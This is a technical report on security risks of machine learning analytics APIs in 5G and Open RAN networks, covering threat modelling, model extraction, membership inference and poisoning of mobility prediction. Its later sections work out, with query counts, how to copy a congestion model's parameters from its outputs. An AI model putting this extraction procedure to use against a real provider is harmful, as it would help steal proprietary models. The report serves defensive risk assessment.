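# Security risks of machine learning APIs offered to and by wireless network operators

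## Network analytics services and the ways to call them

Mobile network operators use machine learning to forecast congestion, predict where devices will move and detect faults. A model for one of these tasks takes measurements from the network, such as the number of devices in a cell (the area that one base station antenna covers) and the share of radio capacity they use. It turns them into an estimate, for example that the cell will probably be congested at six in the evening. Operators, equipment vendors and cloud companies increasingly offer such models as services. Other companies' software uses these services through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that a server accepts over a network. The provider is the party that runs the model, and a caller is any person, company or program that sends it requests.

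A model that outsiders can call carries risks that a model used only inside one company largely avoids. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its inputs and outputs. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether its training data included a given record, person or dataset. Endpoint misuse is a looser category that covers overloading the service, running up charges on a stolen credential, and using accurate answers to do harm, such as choosing when to jam a cell. The severity of each risk depends on what a caller can send and receive, which differs considerably among the arrangements mobile networks offer.

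### One request through the 5G core

The 5G core is the software at the center of a mobile network. It registers devices, sets up their data connections and applies the terms of each subscription. 3GPP, the body that standardizes mobile networks, divides the core into components that exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. One of these, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), produces predictions as well as statistics about the past. According to *Security and Privacy Implications of 3GPP AI/ML Services for 6G* (Sarikaya and Schott, 2025), it uses performance measurements, configuration data and alarms from the operator's management systems, plus data from other core components and from applications.

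Within the NWDAF, the Model Training Logical Function (MTLF) trains the models, and the Analytics Logical Function (AnLF) runs them on fresh data and provides the results (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025, *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*). An operator can install both functions in one NWDAF or in different ones. Trained models can go into a separate store, the Analytics Data Repository Function (ADRF). The rules for storing, fetching and deleting them are in *5G; 5G System; Analytics Data Repository Services; Stage 3* (2026), a 3GPP specification republished by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

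Suppose a delivery company needs to know how congested the network will be around one of its vans. Its planning software runs outside the operator's network, so it sends the request to the Network Exposure Function (NEF), the gateway through which outside applications reach core services. ETSI's *5G; 5G System; Network Data Analytics signalling flows; Stage 3* (2026) gives the sequence of messages. The request specifies a type of analytics and includes parameters. The NEF checks that the operator has authorized the application for that type, and that the parameters comply with the operator's restrictions on outside requests. If both checks pass, the NEF forwards the request into the core network.

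A large network may contain several NWDAFs, each covering its own area or specializing in certain analytics. The Network Repository Function (NRF) serves as their directory. According to iTecSpec's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description*, a copy of the 3GPP architecture specification, the NRF stores a profile of each NWDAF's capabilities so that a component that needs analytics can find an NWDAF that supplies them. The NRF also issues access tokens, which are signed, expiring credentials that specify which service the holder may use.

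The NEF then sends the chosen NWDAF an HTTP request with an identifier for the analytics and a set of filters. The NWDAF collects input data that depends on the analytics requested. To estimate the load on a network slice (a virtual network that an operator sets aside for one customer or purpose), it can get the number of registered devices from one core component, the number of open data sessions from another, and averages from the management system. The AnLF computes the result, which is sent back to the delivery company through the NEF. Core components, and applications that the operator trusts, send the same request directly to the NWDAF.

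When a request needs several NWDAFs, one of them collects and combines the others' answers. For congestion analytics, that NWDAF may first have to request the device's location from the core, so even a query about network load can involve a user's location data. Callers can also subscribe once and receive a notification each time an event occurs, so a caller can receive far more answers than it sends requests. An operator can also place a coordinating component, the DCCF, between callers and the NWDAF. If a second caller wants analytics that the DCCF already receives for a first, the DCCF can supply them without contacting the NWDAF again, so an operator that keeps logs only at the NWDAF would miss the second recipient.

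### Analytics in the radio network

Analytics services run in two places, the core and the radio access network, which consists of the base stations and the software that runs them. Open RAN splits the base station into units with open interfaces between them, so that an operator can combine equipment from several vendors. It also adds a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) to manage the whole, as Sarikaya and Schott describe. The O-RAN specifications define two versions of the controller. The near-real-time RIC acts within about a second and runs applications called xApps, which might move devices from a crowded cell to an emptier one. The non-real-time RIC works on longer timescales and runs rApps, which might decide which cells to switch off overnight. Vendors other than the controller's maker can write both xApps and rApps. Authorized callers receive analytics about the radio network from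 the near-real-time RIC through an O-RAN interface called Y1. Like the delivery company, a Y1 caller receives conclusions about the network but supplies none of the measurements behind them.

### Who serves whom

A vendor or cloud company can host a model and answer an operator's requests, or deliver the model for the operator to run. Nadar and Härri built a prototype of the second arrangement at EURECOM, a French research institute, and describe it in *Enhancing Network Data Analytics Functions*. They connected an open-source NWDAF to an outside AI platform and uploaded one model, a neural network for detecting abnormal traffic, with a description of its purpose and input features (weekday, hour, minute and volume of internet data). When a client requested anomaly detection, the NWDAF sent the platform a description of the required model, received the best match, ran it and notified the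 client. The experiment showed that the connection works, but it included only one model and no attacker, so it did not test security.

Nadar and Härri also observed that 3GPP did not intend to standardize the format or process for sharing models across vendors. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (Romero and Suyama, 2025) does list multi-vendor model sharing among the additions in Release 18, a later edition of the standards. Even so, the two companies still have to settle much of the arrangement between themselves. In this direction, the vendor has to protect its model, and the operator may not want the vendor to accumulate its network data.

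An operator can also serve outside customers, as in the delivery example. Much of the public work on these services goes through CAMARA, a Linux Foundation project that writes common APIs for operators, and the GSMA, the operators' trade association. GSMA's *China Unicom supports cloud-based automated driving* (2025) is a case study of a driving application that uses CAMARA's Connectivity Insights API to check the state of the network along the planned route before a vehicle sets out. Outside customers are the most varied callers, and usually the ones the operator knows least about.

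Finally, operators provide analytics to each other when subscribers roam. The home network holds the subscription and the device's history, while the visited network has the cells that the device is using, so each has data that the other lacks. Under ETSI's procedure, each operator designates an NWDAF as its exchange point. When a component in the visited network requests analytics about a group of devices, that network's exchange point checks the roaming agreement, removes its own subscribers from the list and forwards the rest to the home network's exchange point. The home network checks the agreement again and, where the analytics require it, the users' consent. It then computes the result and may trim it according to its own policy.

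A home network can also request analytics from a visited network about its subscribers abroad, and the home network remains responsible for checking consent. Roaming partners have contracts, which makes them easier to hold accountable than an anonymous developer. But the requests concern individual subscribers, whom the visited network identifies by their permanent identifiers, and the partner receiving the analytics may be a competitor in other markets.

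### What the caller sends and what comes back

A provider can tell who the callers are from the direction of exposure. The possible attacks depend more on the kind of access the callers have than on who they are.

An inference endpoint is a network address where a caller sends an input and receives the model's output. The caller chooses the input, which doesn't have to come from measurements of a real cell. It can invent a cell with 900 devices and no traffic, change one number, send it again and see how the output changes. Many methods for copying a model rely on this freedom to invent inputs. A provider can reject impossible values, but it will struggle to tell an unusual cell from a fictitious one.

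In an analytics request, the caller names a target, such as a cell or a device, and the network supplies the model's input. Nokia's *Congestion Insights*, a developer guide from May 2024, describes one such request on the developer platform through which Nokia sells access to network functions. The calling program identifies a device by its phone number or internet address and, if it wants a forecast or past data, gives a start and an end time. It receives one of four congestion levels: none, low, medium or high. The caller cannot see or set the measurements from which the network derives the level.

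An attacker who cannot choose the input features can only ask about situations that actually arise. It can still choose which targets to name and when, and if it has its own devices, it can choose where to put them. It could also generate traffic in a cell and ask again, though this is slow and costs money. If it runs software on many phones, it may be able to reconstruct some of the model's input by measuring quantities such as signal strength.

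5G-MAG's *CAMARA Connectivity Insights* describes an API that takes a device, an application server and an application profile, which sets quality thresholds. The API returns a rough level of confidence that the network can meet those thresholds. The network provides all the measurements, but if a provider lets callers define their own profiles, a caller could repeat the request with increasingly strict thresholds until the answer changes, and so learn more about the underlying estimate than a single answer reveals.

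Another CAMARA interface, Session Insights, comes closer to an inference endpoint. CableLabs' *From Insight to Action* (2026) describes how an application reports its own performance figures to the operator and receives a quality score, along with a likely cause if the score is poor. The caller could make up these figures. The operator decides whether a trained model or a simple formula produces the score, and only a trained model would be worth extracting. A security review therefore has to examine each API's parameters, since two services with nearly the same name may let callers do very different things.

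Model retrieval gives callers the most access, because they download the trained model itself instead of asking it for predictions. A component can subscribe to an MTLF, which sends a notification with the model information once a suitable model is available. It can also ask the ADRF for the address of a stored model. ETSI names only two types of component as known callers of the ADRF's model service. NWDAFs may store, retrieve and delete models, while the Location Management Function, which computes device positions, may only retrieve them. Restricting access matters because someone who holds the model has no need to extract it and can query it offline without call limits or logging, so protection depends almost entirely on controlling who may download it.

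### What operators run in late 2026

The specifications are well ahead of the networks. 3GPP introduced the NWDAF in Release 15. Romero and Suyama count one analytics use case in that release, ten in Release 16 and 23 in Release 19. The roaming and retrieval procedures above come from the Release 19 texts that ETSI published in July 2026. Romero and Suyama put the usual gap between specification and implementation at about five years. Of the 23 research papers they examined in detail, none used Release 19, and only one had attempted the slice load analytics from Release 15. None of the most widely used open-source 5G cores had an NWDAF in its official code.

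This is better evidence about research than about commercial networks, since academics build what they have data for and vendors do not publish their products' code. In its *Congestion Insights* overview, updated in May 2026, Nokia calls the NWDAF an essential component of current 5G networks and presents it as the technology behind its congestion service. But Nokia is describing its own product and does not name an operator that runs it. Romero and Suyama propose a standard link between the NWDAF and CAMARA's APIs, and they describe the Spanish operator Telefónica's interest in the idea as exploratory. Someone assessing a congestion API should not assume that it relies on an NWDAF and the checks that 3GPP prescribes for one.

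Evidence of live use is firmer for some neighboring services. The China Unicom case study concerns a named operator and a specific API, although it comes from the trade association that promotes the APIs. On the radio side, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), all employees of the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, report in *6G* a RIC platform and a live system that reduces energy use in the company's Open RAN network. TM Forum, an industry association, validated the energy system at Level 4 of its scale for network autonomy. Rakuten itself estimates that the system saves about 20% of the radio network's energy. The system is evidence that operators have put such controllers into service, but it does not show whether outside callers reach them over Y1.

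CAMARA also has a set of interfaces called Model as Service. They let a developer upload documents to a knowledge base, connect a large language model to it and offer the result as a question-answering assistant. They are unrelated to congestion or mobility. CAMARA's *Model As A Service* lists the project as still in the "sandbox" stage for early work and its first version as 0.1.0, released on 18 September 2025.

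China Mobile uses all three interfaces, according to GSMA's *China Mobile’s Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) transforms enterprise knowledge into AI services* (2025). The company credits them with cutting development time by more than half and with zero leakage from customers' knowledge bases. It offers no measurements for either claim, and leaks may have gone undetected. The service is an example of an operator running models that outside callers can question in their own words. An attacker would mostly want the customer's documents. CAMARA scheduled its next joint release, Sync 26, for the autumn of 2026, so a customer should ask which version a provider has implemented.

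Other designs exist only as proposals. In *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service*, Chraiti and Saimler (2026) observe that an application today picks a model in a distant data center and the network only carries the traffic, so neither side can guarantee how long an answer takes. They propose that the network sell the model and the connection together under a contract called an AI Session, which fixes the model version, where the model runs, how the traffic is treated, the scope of the user's consent and the billing. A session is in force only while the reserved computing capacity and the reserved network treatment are both valid, and service must stop once consent lapses.

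If the design worked as intended, a provider could cut off a caller's access to the model and the network in one step and attribute every call to a session. Chraiti, of Sabancı University, and Saimler, of Ericsson Research, simulated the design under load and with moving users. It remains a plan for delivering AI services and does not cover attacks on the model.

### A congestion service as a running example

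This report uses a hypothetical service as its example, because published services differ too much and disclose too little for any one of them to support all the calculations that a security assessment needs. The provider runs an inference endpoint that takes 20 numerical features of a cell, including the number of connected devices, the share of radio capacity in use, the average signal quality and the hour of the day. The endpoint returns four probabilities, one for each congestion level from none to high. A typical response might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20, which makes medium congestion the most likely. Seeing all four probabilities is called score access, while seeing only the word "medium", as Nokia's callers do, is called label access.

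The natural customer is a small operator that buys forecasts from a vendor, since it has the 20 measurements for its own cells. Say it watches 500 cells and asks about each of them every 15 minutes. That makes 96 calls per cell per day, and

500 × 96 = 48,000 calls per day.

Spread evenly, this is one call every 1.8 seconds. A customer that checks all its cells at once would instead send a burst of 500 calls every 15 minutes. Both patterns are ordinary use, so any limit on calls has to allow them.

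The example deliberately favors attackers by letting them send any 20 numbers and receive detailed scores. If the same service were offered as an analytics request, the caller would name a cell and the service would look up the 20 features itself. The honest customer would still make 48,000 calls a day. An attacker making as many calls would learn less, because a cell's state usually changes little in 15 minutes and many answers would repeat what earlier ones had revealed.

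## Working out who could attack and what they can see

A threat assessment sets out who could harm a service, how they would do it, and which risks deserve attention first. The assessor starts by listing the assets, which are the things someone could steal, expose or damage. The assessor then lists everyone who can reach the service, including people who would never sign a contract for it, and records what each of them can send, what they see in return, and what they would gain from an attack. The assessor ranks the risks last, because an attack that is easy for one caller may be impossible for another.

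In the congestion example, the assets are the trained model, the records used to train it, the accuracy of the forecasts, and the credentials and call allowances that customers pay for. The measurements that customers send are also assets, although the provider does not own them.

The industry's own threat model, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), follows much the same order. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the O-RAN specifications, prepared it, and ETSI republished it. It covers roles and critical assets first, then threat agents, vulnerabilities and threats, and finally severity and likelihood. It has separate lists of threats for machine learning systems and the Y1 interface.

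According to a security update from the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), the latest version dates from February 2026, but the initial risk analysis still needs updating to reflect newer security controls. An assessor can reuse the catalogue of threats, but should rescore them against the controls the network has.

### Access and knowledge

Habler, Bitton and colleagues from Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom developed a more detailed threat analysis method for machine learning in O-RAN (*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, 2022). Their method separates what attackers can reach from what they know.

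An attacker with access to the model sees either its output scores or only its predicted labels. Access to data takes six forms. They range from access to the processed training set to control over only the signals from the attacker's own phone, or possession of a reference dataset that resembles the training data. The other three are access to raw measurements, to the features computed from them, and to the training labels.

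An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from the exact algorithm and its settings to just the general task, such as predicting a user's quality of service from the state of nearby cells. Their knowledge of the data ranges from the training records themselves to just the overall statistical distribution of those records.

The distinction between access and knowledge matters because a provider can withdraw only access. A rival operator that has never seen the vendor's congestion model still understands the task thoroughly and owns measurements similar to the model's training data. A former engineer may know the algorithm but have no way to query the model. It is safer to assume that attackers know the task and can guess the algorithm, and then to work out what access they could also get.

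Habler and colleagues then describe six kinds of actor:

- developers of xApps and rApps, who control only what their own application can reach
- developers of the underlying O-RAN software, who can compromise any application that runs on it
- suppliers of container software, which packages applications and keeps them apart
- suppliers of hardware
- phones and other user devices, which can change their own behavior and feel the effects of the model's decisions
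- outside suppliers of training data or models

The suppliers and developers need not be malicious, since an outside attacker may compromise one of their products and gain its access. None of the six is a customer who pays to call an API, because the method describes people who build, supply or connect to a radio network. Anyone who applies it to a commercial endpoint has to add customers.

### How the method scores a use case

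The full procedure has eight steps. The assessor describes the use case, chooses an actor and a deployment, rates the impact of seven kinds of threat, and grades the actor's capabilities. A reusable table then matches each attack technique to the capabilities it requires. From these entries the assessor computes the risks, ranks them and chooses countermeasures. The seven threats include extraction and membership inference, along with attacks that mislead the model, corrupt it, exhaust its computing resources or reveal other facts about its training data. For each technique,

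risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood.

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the technique performed in earlier research. Impact runs from 2 for "very low" to 10 for "very high" in the worked example. Likelihood is the average of the actor's grades, each between 0 and 1, on the capabilities the technique needs. The highest possible risk is therefore 10.

Habler and colleagues applied this to traffic steering, in which a model helps decide which cell should serve each phone. Their attacker is one or more malicious phones. The table gives their ratings for extraction, membership inference and poisoning, which ranked highest. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts a model by slipping crafted data into its training set.

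| Attack by a malicious phone | Effectiveness | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction with label access | 0.3 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Extraction with score access | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Membership inference with label access | 0.3 | 0.72 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Membership inference with score access | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Membership inference with the model itself | 0.8 | 0.78 | 4 | 2.50 |
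| Poisoning with the model itself | 1.0 | 0.79 | 10 | 7.90 |

The likelihood is zero when a phone attempts an attack that needs the model's probabilities, because a phone can tell which cell is serving it but never sees those probabilities. For a caller who does see scores, score access is rated more effective than label access, at 0.5 against 0.3. The zeros also depart from the published formula, a plain average in which one missing capability would only lower the likelihood. Setting the likelihood to zero, as the worked tables do, is sensible when an attack cannot proceed without the missing capability.

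Extraction scores low mainly because Habler and colleagues rate its impact as very low. That is reasonable for an operator that uses the model to run its own network, since a copy elsewhere does it little harm. A vendor whose income comes from selling predictions would rate the impact higher. Raising it from 2 to 8 and changing nothing else would increase the score for label-access extraction from 0.41 to about 1.7.

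The two highest scores depend on the assumption that the phone can obtain the model. Habler and colleagues assume this because O-RAN is open, so an attacker might download the model from a repository. However, their general description of a phone's capabilities gives it only label access and knowledge of the task. For a proprietary model behind an endpoint, both scores should fall steeply unless the attacker can get a copy another way.

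All these figures are expert judgments, so risks of 0.86 for membership inference and 0.41 for extraction don't mean that the first is twice as likely. The exercise is useful because a reader who disagrees with a judgment can see it, change it and check whether the ranking is affected.

### What later rankings change

Sanon, Sant and Schotten factor in the effort of defense when they rank attacks in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, a 2025 study mainly from DFKI, the German research center for artificial intelligence. They sort about a dozen named attack methods into four groups: realistic, unrealistic, impractical because they demand too much of the attacker, and solvable with existing techniques.

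The reasoning about whether hardening a model is worthwhile comes from earlier work by Raff and colleagues. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and attackers mislead it on 1% of inputs. Its overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05%. If hardening lowers the model's accuracy below 94.05%, it does more harm than the attacks it prevents, unless the errors that attackers cause are especially harmful.

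Most methods in the DFKI ranking craft misleading inputs, and the study does not rate extraction or membership inference. The closest method it rates is ZOO, which sends repeated queries to find out how to change an input so that the model gets it wrong. Sanon and colleagues call this solvable because a provider can monitor queries and limit their rate. Extraction also relies on repeated queries, so the same controls might help. But a rate limit that allows the honest customer's 48,000 calls a day would not block an attacker who makes the same number.

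The ranking treats access to the model inconsistently. All five methods in the "realistic" group require access to the model's internals, and they are in that group largely because they need little computation. Another method is in the "impractical" group partly because it requires full access to the model. Assessors should avoid copying this weakness and consider access first, because a method's low computing needs don't help a caller who cannot get the model.

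*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) adds actors whose permissions are valid. It lists five adversaries: a malicious vendor, a compromised software build, an honest rApp with more access than its job requires, an attacker who gets in through the environment where rApps run, and one who gets in through the administrators' controls.

In one hypothetical scenario, an energy-saving rApp is allowed to read network-wide load figures and handover records, which show devices moving between cells. An attacker breaks into the rApp and gains its credentials. The platform already sends the rApp fresh data every minute, so the attacker can copy it without making extra requests, and a provider that monitored only the number of calls would not notice.

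An earlier industry report rated threats from rApps as medium, on the ground that they mainly degrade service. Riggio argues for a higher rating because the data involved can also reveal how users move. As in the dispute over extraction, the score depends on whose losses the assessor counts.

### The callers of the congestion service

Suppose a vendor sells the congestion endpoint to small operators. One of those operators passes forecasts on to business customers and roaming partners as analytics requests, and also runs xApps from other companies in its radio network. The callers then look like this:

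| Caller | Can send | Can see | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival operator with its own account | Any 20 numbers | Four probabilities | A copy of the model; signs that a competitor's data trained it |
| Business customer | A cell or device, and a time | One congestion level | Forecasts to resell; the best moment to disrupt a cell |
| Roaming partner | Identifiers of devices that the agreement covers | Analytics about those devices and the cells they use | Subscribers' movements; a competitor's weak spots |
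| Third-party xApp | Whatever its permissions allow, perhaps altered measurements | Measurements and predictions inside the controller | Examples for a surrogate; users' data |
| Thief of credentials | Anything the victim may send | Anything the victim may see | The victim's opportunities, at the victim's expense |

The rival operator poses the greatest extraction risk. Habler and colleagues rate the effectiveness of extraction with access to the model's scores at 0.5. With an assumed likelihood of 0.7 and an assumed impact of 8, the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 8 = 2.8. The business customer cannot choose the model's inputs and sees only a label. With an effectiveness of 0.3, an assumed likelihood of 0.4 and the same impact, the risk from the customer is about 1.0. A provider may prefer other numbers, but it would need a good reason to rank the customer above the rival.

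What a credential thief can see depends on the victim. Credentials stolen from a business customer reveal congestion levels, while those stolen from a small operator give the thief the same access as the rival operator, without needing a contract or a verified name. The thief's API calls are also mixed in with the victim's own. For the roaming partner, extraction is a minor concern, and the main risk is to the subscribers its requests identify.

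The xApp is the hardest attacker to classify because its access varies so much between networks. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) considers a malicious xApp that can read and write the data store shared by applications on the controller. Such an xApp could look there for leftover training data, which might show whether a particular record was used in training without any need to infer it. It could also collect the model's inputs and outputs to train a surrogate, or alter one user's data and watch whether the model's behavior changes.

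Dayaratne and colleagues describe these attacks but do not carry them out. They assume broad access, which fits earlier findings by the O-RAN Alliance's security group that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorization. The Alliance now requires least-privilege authorization for APIs, which means giving each application only the access it needs. An assessor should find out what a given xApp can actually read and write. If it can read the whole store, it should rank above the rival operator because it doesn't need an account at the endpoint or have to call it.

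### What an operator's own queries reveal

The vendor sees the data in every request it answers. The small operator's calls add up to about 17.5 million rows of measurements a year. The vendor can use these to work out which cells are close to capacity, where traffic is growing and when equipment failed. An operator would normally keep this information from its competitors, who may also be the vendor's customers. Anyone who breaks into the vendor's logs would get it too.

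The danger to individual users is smaller because the features describe whole cells, not people. Some risk remains, because a rural cell at night may serve only one or two phones, and Riggio warns that combining network data with outside datasets can expose users' locations and habits.

The operator can replace cell names with random labels, since the model does not need the names, but a cell beside a stadium may still be recognizable from its traffic on match days. Running the model on the operator's own equipment would keep the measurements in-house, but it would expose the vendor's model.

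### Attackers without an account

Some attackers don't need to call the API or hold a credential for it. Phones generate the measurements that network models use, so anyone who controls enough phones can influence a model. In the congestion example, a bag of phones can raise a cell's count of connected devices.

In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues at Lund University and Ericsson simulated an attack of this kind on the sort of model an NWDAF might run. The model predicts which base station a device will use and how long it will stay there, and a prediction counts as correct only if both parts are right. The researchers generated five days of movement for 10,000 subscribers on an Indian operator's base station layout, trained the model on the first four days and tested it on the fifth. It was right 75% of the time for commuters, who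 are the easiest to predict.

The attackers gave pairs of devices the same subscriber identity and placed the devices in each pair in different parts of the city. When one switched off, the other switched on, so the network recorded a single subscriber moving back and forth between the two locations. With 100 hostile devices, accuracy dropped from 75% to 40%.

That figure is an average over all devices, including the hostile ones. Predictions for the honest subscribers barely changed. The average fell because 200 hostile devices generated 142,560 records in the researchers' data, more than the 110,811 from the 10,000 commuters. Carrying a batch of phones along a street, which involves no cloned identities, had little effect.

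The real harm would come later, if the operator mistook the lower average for a change in people's habits and retrained the model on the polluted data. Al Atiiq and colleagues warn of this but measured only the fall in accuracy. They also found that k-means, a simple method for sorting data into groups, separated the hostile devices from the rest, largely because they stayed connected for the same length of time at every stop. Attackers could vary the timing to avoid detection, but longer stays would give them fewer records to lower the average with.

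## Estimating how easily a model can be copied

Habler and colleagues' effectiveness ratings for extraction summarize attacks on other people's models. Once a provider has decided what would count as a successful copy, it can better estimate how easily its own model can be copied, partly by calculation and partly by experiment.

### What counts as a copy

The strictest way to copy a model is to recover its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, calls this exact extraction and distinguishes it from functional imitation, in which the attacker trains a different model to give similar answers.

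There are two common ways to score an imitation. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. Accuracy is the share on which the surrogate's answer is correct. For N test inputs, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define them as

fidelity = (inputs where surrogate and target agree) / N

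accuracy = (inputs where the surrogate is correct) / N.

A surrogate's accuracy (how often it is right) can differ from its fidelity (how often it agrees with the target). If the target is right on 90% of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on whether they disagree where the target was right or where it was wrong. A company that wants to sell forecasts cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants a private copy to practice on, for example to find inputs that the target gets wrong, needs fidelity.

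Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured it on held-out records and on points drawn uniformly at random from all possible inputs. One copy of a neural network agreed with its target on 98.2% of the records but only 94.3% of the random points, while a copy of one decision tree agreed on 87.2% of the records and 100% of the random points.

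A single percentage can also mislead. If 80% of the cells in a test have no congestion, a surrogate that always returns "none" scores 80% but is worthless, so a provider should report agreement for each congestion level separately. If callers can see the probability of each level, the provider should also compare the target's probabilities with the surrogate's. Tramèr and colleagues halve the sum of the absolute differences. If the target returns 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 and the surrogate returns 0.05, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.20, both predict "medium", but this measure gives a difference of 0.10. For a model that returns a number instead of a category, *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with the overall variation in the target's outputs.

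In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined sets of almost equally accurate surrogates for tabular, medical imaging and language tasks. Surrogates with about the same fidelity to the target still differed considerably on other measures, including fairness between groups. A thief who sells forecasts from such a copy may therefore be selling a worse product than the copy's fidelity suggests.

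### Solving for the parameters

Suppose the congestion service runs a four-class logistic model, one of the simplest models that return probabilities. For each congestion level, the model multiplies the 20 features by 20 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a score z for that level. The model then turns the four scores into probabilities:

p(level) = e^z(level) / (e^z(none) + e^z(low) + e^z(medium) + e^z(high)).

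The model has 84 parameters, 20 weights and a constant for each of four levels, but only 63 are independent. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between levels matter. With "high" as the reference level, each of the other three levels has 21 differences.

An attacker can isolate these differences by dividing one probability by another, which cancels the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm:

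ln(p(medium) / p(high)) = z(medium) − z(high).

The right-hand side is a linear expression with 21 unknowns, since the attacker chose the features and knows their values. Each answer supplies three such equations, comparing none, low and medium with high. The fourth probability adds nothing because the four always sum to 1. The attacker therefore needs

63 unknowns ÷ 3 equations per answer = 21 answers.

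Each of the 21 inputs must add new information, and a simple way to ensure this is to start with one ordinary cell and change one feature at a time. Suppose the first answer is 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20, so that ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.099. The attacker then raises the share of radio capacity in use by 0.1 and receives 0.04, 0.12, 0.56 and 0.28, so that ln(0.56/0.28) = 0.693. The logarithm fell by about 0.405 over a step of 0.1, so the weight for medium minus the weight for high is about −4.05 for this feature. Nineteen more changes give the remaining weights, and the starting cell then gives the constants.

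At the honest customer's average pace of one call every 1.8 seconds, the 21 calls take 38 seconds. A customer that had planned to make 48,000 calls a day could stop paying within the first minute, although it would have to copy the model again whenever the provider retrained it. The attacker can use a 22nd call to check its guess that the model is logistic. If the recovered parameters predict that answer to the last digit, the guess was almost certainly right.

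Tramèr and colleagues showed that the method works on real services. They recovered two-class logistic models with 41 calls on average, and the copies agreed with the targets on every test input. They fitted the parameters numerically for models with more classes, using about one call per parameter, which would be 84 calls for the congestion model. A model with 530 parameters took 530 calls to copy perfectly, and half as many gave 99.96% agreement on held-out records. Copying a model that recognizes handwritten digits from Amazon's prediction service took 650 calls and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The researchers had trained the Amazon models in their own accounts, so they could confirm the results without taking anyone's property.

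Hiding how the inputs are prepared offers little protection. If the provider rescales a feature before it reaches the model, the weights the attacker recovers already include the scaling. If the provider treats the hour of the day as 24 separate categories, the attacker needs 43 answers instead of 21: one for each hour and one for each of the other 19 features. Amazon's service sorted numbers into bins with undisclosed edges, and Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by changing one value at a time until the output jumped.

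### What makes the calculation harder

With rounding, each equation gives a range instead of an exact value. At two decimal places, 0.60 could be anything from 0.595 to 0.605, and the weight difference of −4.05 in the example could be anything between about −4.7 and −3.5. Rounding affects small probabilities more, and one that rounds to 0.00 has no usable logarithm. This makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out, because the attacker can use larger steps and more calls, then fit the parameters that best explain all the answers.

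When the service returns only a label, a single answer no longer gives the attacker an equation, because "medium" shows only that medium had the highest score. The attacker has to search for points where the label changes. It starts with one input labelled medium and another labelled high, queries the midpoint, and keeps halving the gap. Ten calls locate the change to within a thousandth of the original distance. The medium and high scores are equal at that point, which gives the attacker one equation.

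An attacker who sees only labels can recover the boundaries between levels but not the probabilities, because doubling every weight and constant would leave all the labels unchanged. Without that overall scale, 62 unknowns remain, and finding them with 62 searches of ten calls each would take 620 calls. This is a rough minimum, since the attacker also has to find starting points and cover enough different boundaries. For two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 calls with a search of this kind, 50 times as many as with probabilities. With a method that chose its inputs adaptively, they matched the target on more than 99% of test inputs after 827 calls.

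Neural networks have more parameters, and the equations for recovering them have no simple solution. In the congestion service, a network with one hidden layer of 20 units would have 504 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network of the same design with 2,225 parameters. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of held-out records after one call for every two parameters, and on 99.96% after five calls per parameter. The fitting procedure can stop at a good but imperfect solution, so an exact copy is not guaranteed.

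The table applies these figures to the congestion service. The last row extends the five-calls rule to a network far larger than any in that experiment, so it gives only an indication of scale.

| Model and answers | Basis | Calls | Time at the honest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exact probabilities | 3 equations per answer | 21 | 38 seconds |
| Logistic, labels only | 62 searches of 10 calls | 620 | 19 minutes |
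| Network with 20 hidden units, probabilities | 5 calls per parameter | 2,520 | 76 minutes |
| Network with two hidden layers of 256 units, probabilities | 5 calls per parameter | 360,980 | 7.5 days |

Decision trees need a different attack. A tree sorts inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same answer, so its scores change in jumps. An attacker can identify a region by its exact score, then vary each feature to find where the region ends. Tramèr and colleagues copied a 26-region tree on the BigML service with 1,722 calls. They needed only 1,150 when they left some features blank, because BigML then revealed how far down the tree the input had gone. For a tree with 318 regions, incomplete inputs cut the number of calls from 101,057 to 29,609. A provider can prevent this faster attack by rejecting requests with missing features.

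The calculation is hardest for analytics requests, because the caller never learns the 20 numbers that the network passed to the model and cannot write an equation without them. An attacker could estimate some of them with its own phones, but errors in those estimates would lead to errors in the weights. The attacker can instead train a separate forecaster for the cells it has watched, using its own measurements and the returned levels. That forecaster may still be useful, but the attacker would learn little from it about how the network's model treats other cells.

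### Training a surrogate

Most attackers will not know what type of model they are querying, and many will not care about its parameters. They can send inputs to the endpoint and train a surrogate model on them, using the returned outputs as labels. This works with any type of target model. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how well the attacker chooses the inputs.

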